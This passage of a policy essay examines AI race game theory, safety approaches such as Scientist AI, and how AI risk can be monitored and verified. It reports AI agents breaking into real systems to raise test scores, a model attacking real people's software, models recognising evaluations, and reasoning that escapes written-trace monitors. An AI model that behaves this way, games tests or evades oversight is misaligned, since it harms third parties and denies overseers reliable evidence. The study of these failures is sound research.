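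In this model, a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each team chooses a caution of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they become fully cautious and the risk disappears.

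Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Armstrong and his coauthors leave out two possibilities that matter for governments. In their model, a team can be more careful but cannot agree with the others to stop, and it loses no more in a disaster than it would have gained from a safe win. In the two-state game above, a state loses ten times as much in a catastrophe as it gains by winning, so restraint can be the better choice even when the risk is fairly small.

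Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove the second limit. In their model two states choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a small lead in capability usually decides the race. Their formulas then give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning | What self-interested states do |
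|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

When the outcome of the race is harder to predict, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. A state that is well ahead may prefer to pause, while the state behind may take a last chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues concede that the states in their model choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course.

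Fudenberg and Koh allow for that. In their July model, two firms keep developing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other does. If each can see at once when the other stops, both eventually stop. But if each learns this only after a delay and suspects that the other will never stop, they continue until disaster is certain. Their second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In this model, low risk leads only to racing, medium risk can lead to either racing or restraint, and high risk leads to restraint even without a treaty.

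Observation therefore helps in these models but does harm in the 2013 model. This is because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, while the teams in the 2013 model can use what they learn only to decide how much risk to take.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion, that racing is the only rational strategy even when a catastrophe would ruin everyone. It assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later. The two-state game gives the same result if a state is sure that its rival will race and that its own program adds no danger. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from their assumptions about the size of the prize and the rival's behavior, which mathematics cannot settle.

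### Three views of the danger

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, thinks the danger from advanced AI should unite governments. In September 2026 he said it was a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). AI companies have said they would slow down if competition didn't prevent it, but Bengio thinks they can slow down despite the competition.

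Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to make an AI far more capable than humans pursue the goals its builders intend, so it would kill everyone no matter who built it. They want governments to enforce an international ban, with military strikes if necessary. In the game, they put *p* close to 100 percent. A government that agreed with them would refrain even if it saw little more than a one-in-ten chance that its rival would too.

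Others see advanced AI mainly as a contest. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay that disputes this view, quotes a commentator who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. People can hold this view and still accept that AI is dangerous if they believe the other side will build it anyway.

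That belief is the weak point. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the risks of war and of losing control are highest in that case. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is strategically sound. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. A company's investment plan gives American officials a reason to worry, but it does not prove that the Chinese government has decided to race whatever the risks.

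A third group thinks the catastrophic risk is overstated. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They also warn that drastic measures against an unlikely catastrophe could concentrate power. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, similarly criticizes fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he considers unequal access to powerful AI the biggest risk.

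Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but he was the victim of the July breach, so he has little reason to play down what AI agents can do. The breach counts against the idea that ordinary safeguards are already enough, but it does not show that AI systems could defeat a determined human effort to shut them down, which is the claim the skeptics doubt most.

### What experts and insiders expect

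Expert opinion is divided. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. According to Roussel and colleagues, median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent.

Only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team contacted replied, and they did so before today's agents existed. They also estimated the total danger from AI, whereas *p* in the game is the danger that one state's program adds. The survey is therefore better evidence of disagreement than of the true risk. That disagreement is itself a problem, because groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments stopped cooperating once they were unsure where the danger began.

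Some employees of AI companies are alarmed. In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 percent. A colleague resigned over what he considered reckless risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These employees know things that outsiders don't, but "many" is imprecise, and the most worried may be the most willing to talk to reporters.

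The heads of two AI companies describe a trust dilemma almost exactly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, Amodei announced a slowdown anyway, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

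### The Security Council meeting of September 23, 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and used it to call a meeting on AI. It was the council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Bengio, Amodei, Delangue and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the ambassadors, and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

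Several governments accepted the warning. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were right and promised to make control of AI central to next year's G20 talks. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, said countries must now regulate AI as they once regulated the atom.

The United States disagreed. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. He said the United States was already taking steps to develop the technology safely and other countries should build their own capacity to understand and use it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. A State Department official had taken the same position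 in June, urging governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave more weight to common dangers. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address risks from both AI itself and its use. He also wanted countries to act against terrorists who misuse AI, avoid an arms race and leave final decisions to humans. But Fu spent much of the speech on access to technology, criticizing exclusive blocs and defending every country's right to choose its own AI suppliers. He returned to that theme at the council on November 24, warning against "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

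Both positions suit the countries that hold them. The United States leads in frontier AI and has the most to lose from limits on it. China trails, wants access to foreign technology, and prefers oversight through the United Nations, where it has a Security Council veto. The leader and the follower also disagreed in 1946, though then the leader proposed international control. Speeches like these are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous either government thinks AI is.

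### What Trump has said

President Trump's remarks are more revealing because they changed within a few weeks. On September 14, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". During a visit to Ireland that month, he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Later in September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. At a summit in Washington on September 24, Xi said AI development must always be "under human control", and the two governments agreed to open a channel for talks on AI.

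In October, Trump announced a government task force on superintelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

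In the two-state game, a government may race because it thinks *p* is low or because it expects its rival to race anyway. Calling the danger a hoax fits the first reason, while accepting guardrails on condition that China does not get far ahead fits the second. Proof of Chinese restraint could sway a government that fears falling behind, but not one that sees no danger. Trump's November remarks fit both reasons, and two months of changing statements are too little to show a settled belief.

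## Is there a cheap substitute for dangerous AI?

A government that doubts the danger of AI might still accept limits on it if a safer kind of AI could do the same work, because the government would then give up little by accepting them.

Chemists could replace CFCs because a refrigerant can work without chlorine, the part of a CFC that destroys ozone. HFC-134a, for example, contains none. With AI, the same capability may be both useful and dangerous. A model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. A model that can pursue a goal for days and get around obstacles is valuable to a business, but would be hard to stop if it had the wrong goal.

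Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that these parts can be separated. They say an AI system's agency, or its capacity to pursue goals, depends on its intelligence, its goals and its means of acting. Developers could limit the goals and the means while still increasing the intelligence.

### Specialized systems

The simplest way to limit an AI system is to build it for one task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but it cannot write an email or break into a computer network. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists narrow expertise as one way to reduce the danger, along with restricting a system's actions and how far ahead it can plan.

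If a specialized AI system works as well as a general one, a company gains nothing over its competitors by choosing the general one. Spray can makers were in a similar position in 1978, when the alternatives to CFCs were cheaper. But much of what AI companies sell is open-ended work. A programming assistant has to understand a business problem, write the code, test it and explain the result, and a company that sold a separate system for each step would lose customers to one that sold a general model.

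Making an AI system narrow greatly reduces the risk of losing control of it, but doesn't always reduce the risk of misuse. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

### Safety training and what it costs

The leading companies keep their models general and try to make them safe. They train the models to follow developers' intentions and refuse dangerous requests, then add safeguards such as filters.

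When safety training makes a model less capable, researchers often call the loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterward. If the score falls from 80 to 76, the tax is 4 points.

Studies differ on whether making a model safer makes it less capable. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training models to be helpful and harmless lowered the scores of small models, while larger ones did as well as before or better. The problem has reappeared in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several studies that found a trade-off between safety and reasoning. But the method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic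 text to a model's original training data, had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that such studies measure different things and cautions against assuming that safety training must make a model less useful.

Safety training can look like a cheap substitute when judged only by test scores, which leave out the extra testing, the delayed releases and the legitimate requests that a model refuses. The scores also do not show that the training worked. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some methods change a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning, and finds evidence consistent with it in some models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity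 test.

A competitor would gain little by skipping safety training altogether, since customers want models that follow instructions, but it could gain by skimping on protection against rare failures that customers never see. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes an opposing force, a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in it. This may well spread practices that help with hiring, but it is less likely to spread one that would make a company lose months of its lead.

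### Scientist AI

Bengio wants to remove the goals from the model itself. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. Current models learn by imitating human writing and then by earning rewards for answers people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps can give a model goals that nobody intended. A model can pick up drives such as self-preservation from human writing, and it can learn to flatter people because flattery can earn a reward.

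The core of a Scientist AI would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the answer might be 0.05.

Developers would first relabel the training data to separate facts from claims. If a company advertises a product as harmless, they would record only that the company made that claim, and the system would have to work out whether it is true. They would then reward the system for explaining this fixed set of data, and never for what happens after it answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for success.

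Separate software would decide whether to release each answer. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so the software withholds it.

Bengio and his coauthors prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

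chance of a dangerous system ≤ *R* × *C*

Possible systems are grouped by how closely their predictions match the ideal predictions. *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

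The proof is short, but it is hard to show that *R* and *C* are small, and the paper concedes that neither can be calculated directly in practice. It argues that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgments that all served the same plan. For example, a system that guards a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. But errors in AI systems often have a common cause, and one blind spot could produce thousands of them. The theorem does not assume independence, but the argument that *R* is tiny is much less certain without it.

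The limit also covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, customers also want AI to carry out tasks, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that many human tasks require agency. Adding an agent restores much of the lost usefulness, but the limit does not cover the resulting system.

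LawZero therefore plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' models. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would predict the consequences, and the agent could go ahead only if the risks were below set limits.

Such a guardrail will sometimes block harmless work. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels agents safe or unsafe must make mistakes. Somebody could build an agent that runs the program on itself, then does something dangerous if the label is "safe" and something harmless if it is "unsafe". So a program that never approves a dangerous agent must reject at least one harmless one. The proof does not show how common such mistakes would be, which is what would matter to a customer.

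LawZero has not yet shown that Scientist AI works. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. Until then, nobody can measure how much less useful agents become when Scientist AI is their guardrail. Agents without the guardrail would probably be faster and refuse less, so a competitor could profit from selling them unless customers or the law demanded the protection.

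### What the companies stand to lose

CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue when the company gave them up, while general-purpose AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. LawZero's $40 million equals about five hours of revenue at that rate. The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter.

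These figures overstate what a safety rule would cost, because companies could keep selling their existing models. But the companies have committed to spending that only much higher revenue can cover, and they expect that revenue to come from better models. DuPont could stop making CFCs and remain a large chemical company, whereas an AI company that fell behind for long might not be able to pay for its data centers.

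### Waiting

Companies could also wait before building more powerful models, to give safety research time to catch up. Society would get the benefits of those models later, but nobody would have to invent a new kind of AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Anthropic has tried a much shorter delay. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks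 very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, and that its current products stay on sale.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

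Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

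| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would add less time than that.

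All these estimates depend on the same model, so they do not confirm one another. The AI Futures Project also favors a much longer slowdown, and its forecasts can change quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect full automation of AI research in 2027, although even the most bullish of them had recently given it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The estimates also measure only time, so if the reassigned employees make the next model safer, Anthropic's delay will have achieved more than the few days estimated.

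Waiting rewards a competitor for refusing more than any other option does, because a company that keeps going can take the lead. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. After Anthropic announced an earlier slowdown, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

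### Could a rule produce better substitutes?

Companies finished most CFC substitutes only after the ozone treaty had guaranteed a market for them. The same may happen with AI. Few customers now pay extra for protection against a catastrophe, but if governments required strong guardrails on every powerful agent, a company with good ones could sell them to its rivals. LawZero might then attract far more than $40 million in funding.

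Part of this argument applies to AI. A rule could redirect enormous sums of money and many engineers, and there are several ideas for them to work on. *Alignment Pretraining* predicts that developers will adopt safety methods more readily when the methods cost little and fit into existing training, so a rule that made every company pay for safety would also reward whoever made it cheaper.

The comparison is weaker on testing. A chemist could confirm that a new refrigerant contained no chlorine, so regulators knew what to demand and manufacturers could tell when they had succeeded. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a powerful AI model is safe. If a rule required models to pass imperfect tests, some companies might pass them without making their models much safer.

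There is also less time to develop a substitute for dangerous AI than there was for CFCs. DuPont expected to need about five years even for CFC substitutes it had already identified. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, a rule adopted now would have about a year to produce results. Governments would probably have to combine the rule with a much longer wait than Anthropic's.

A substitute might also be easy to convert back into the dangerous product. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent others from using Scientist AI's predictor as part of an agent. Scientist AI resembles the denatured reactor fuel of 1946 more than HFC-134a, because its safety would depend on what its owners did with it.

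A rule would therefore be most likely to produce good substitutes for particular uses, such as agents that handle payments or run industrial equipment, where a guardrail could check each action and customers would have their own reasons to want one. It would be least likely to produce them for automated AI research, where a company that refuses to wait stands to gain the most.

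## Can AI risk and AI agreements be monitored?

Governments cannot yet measure how dangerous a powerful AI model is, but they could check whether countries keep certain kinds of agreement about AI. Hazard monitoring measures the danger itself, as the instruments at Halley Bay did for ozone, while verification checks what the parties to an agreement are doing. Verification can work without hazard monitoring, as it did when inspectors confirmed the destruction of declared chemical weapons.

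### What a model can do

A capability test gives a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and records whether the model succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or more attempts might have worked, and a model could also fail on purpose. Testers can also run out of tasks hard enough to show a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved, and METR could not use the results to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

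METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, for example, the model had chosen poor measures of success. But METR's conclusion was a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, including a small amount of information from Anthropic, and another expert could reasonably have disagreed.

### What a model chooses to do

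Behavioral tests give a model a chance to misbehave. Testers might leave a password within an agent's reach, then watch whether the agent uses it and whether it reports doing so. These tests provide more evidence about loss of control than capability tests do, but a model that detects a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its developers' intentions, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

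A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to find out how often this suspicion affected Mythos 5.2's choices by examining the model's internal activity during simulated situations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, which readers would need to know to interpret the other test scores.

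If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less often than about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests therefore put the rate below 0.3 percent. But suppose that in 960 of those tests the model suspected it was being tested, and that its good behavior in them is no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Then only the other 40 tests count, and the upper limit rises to about 7 percent. Even a rate of 0.3 percent would allow 3,000 failures a day in a model that performs a million tasks a day.

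### What incidents reveal

Harm that a model causes outside a test is direct evidence of how it behaves in the real world, but such incidents are hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told the setting was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

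Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

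That is reassuring about the transcripts Anthropic searched, but one of the break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that was looking for such incidents. Outsiders found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling air, but they could not have found this break-in because the records were on private computers.

AISI had an incident of its own in July, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results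 in other companies' models.

This weakens a common excuse for bad test results, which is that the model knew the test wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

### Looking inside

If researchers could read a model's internal activity, they might catch it pretending. At present, companies mostly monitor agents from outside, using a second AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and can stop the agent before it does damage. This works only while the agent needs to write its reasoning down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

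*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) gives a similar account from inside Anthropic. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team used to aim for a complete explanation of how neural networks work, but this proved difficult, and over the past year the team has turned toward research that should help with safety within 18 months.

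The team can increasingly translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense. They also require access to the model's internals, which a company can give to its own staff much more easily than to a foreign government.

### Who checks the companies' conclusions

AI companies hold the best evidence, so outside reviewers depend on what the companies are willing to share. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment, or goals their developers did not intend, is low. It also lists ways these conclusions could be wrong, including that the models may recognize when they are being tested more often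 than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

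Outsiders and the company agreed on the level of risk but disagreed about the reasons for it. The disagreement matters more for the future, because the protection that comes from limited capability shrinks with each new model.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the report of February 2026, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR had only the company's report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR got much more access for a second investigation. Its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

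The greater access came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot check how it got from the evidence to those conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

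Other companies also allow some outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. All four companies cooperated voluntarily.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" AI safety. A verifier needs a definite claim to check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have merely taught the models to score well. This objection seems right for claims that a model is safe, but it applies much less to a promise to use no more than a certain number of chips.

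### Two scientific panels

Two international bodies try to do for AI what the assessment panels do for ozone. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. That edition concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. It also warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go undetected before release.

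The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions and first met in March 2026. Its preliminary report came out on July 1 and covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's central worry is that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence is clear.

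The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two interpretations of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about that risk as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

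Neither AI panel has the standing of the ozone panels. Members of the Montreal Protocol must base changes to their limits on a scientific assessment, but no treaty sets limits on AI that an assessment could change. The AI panels also have no measuring stations and rely largely on what companies and testers publish.

The UN panel's authority is also contested. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and that institutions weaken when they lose the balance between the two. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticizes the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train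 the systems. That omission could affect who is blamed for harm, but the criticism doesn't cast doubt on the panel's account of what the OpenAI agents did.

### No ozone hole yet

Governments accepted the evidence for the ozone hole partly because scientists could collect it without anyone's cooperation. British scientists had measured ozone at the same station since the 1950s, and in 1986 a NASA satellite team confirmed the loss with separate data. Measuring ozone does not change it, and any country could build its own instrument.

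The closest thing to such a measurement for AI may be the length of the tasks a model can complete, which researchers measure by the time a skilled person would need. The UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Even this range is wide, since over two years it implies anything from an 11-fold to a 64-fold increase.

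The curve also measures ability, which is only part of the danger. A model that can work alone for a week is more useful as well as more dangerous, so a government could respond to the curve by speeding up AI development. No comparable series exists for how often models pursue goals of their own, and one based on today's tests would be hard to interpret because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

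The break-in at Hugging Face also resembled the ozone hole in that nobody denied it had happened. But it was a single event with at least two plausible explanations. Scientists settled the cause of the ozone hole by flying aircraft into it, whereas settling the cause of the break-in requires access to OpenAI's model, its training and its records.

Governments could improve on this without a treaty. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so American, Chinese and European institutes could run the same tests on the same model and compare results. That would at least show which tests scientists in rival countries accept. But the most capable models are closed, so measuring them publicly would require the companies' consent or a law.

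### Why a large training run is hard to hide

An agreement would be easier to check if it limited something physical. For AI, the obvious candidate is compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply, because somebody has to make, ship, house and power the chips, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes this general case.

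California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply at training runs of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of this size would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips for three months. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw around 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 35,000 American homes. Fewer newer chips are needed for the same work, but the largest runs have also grown.

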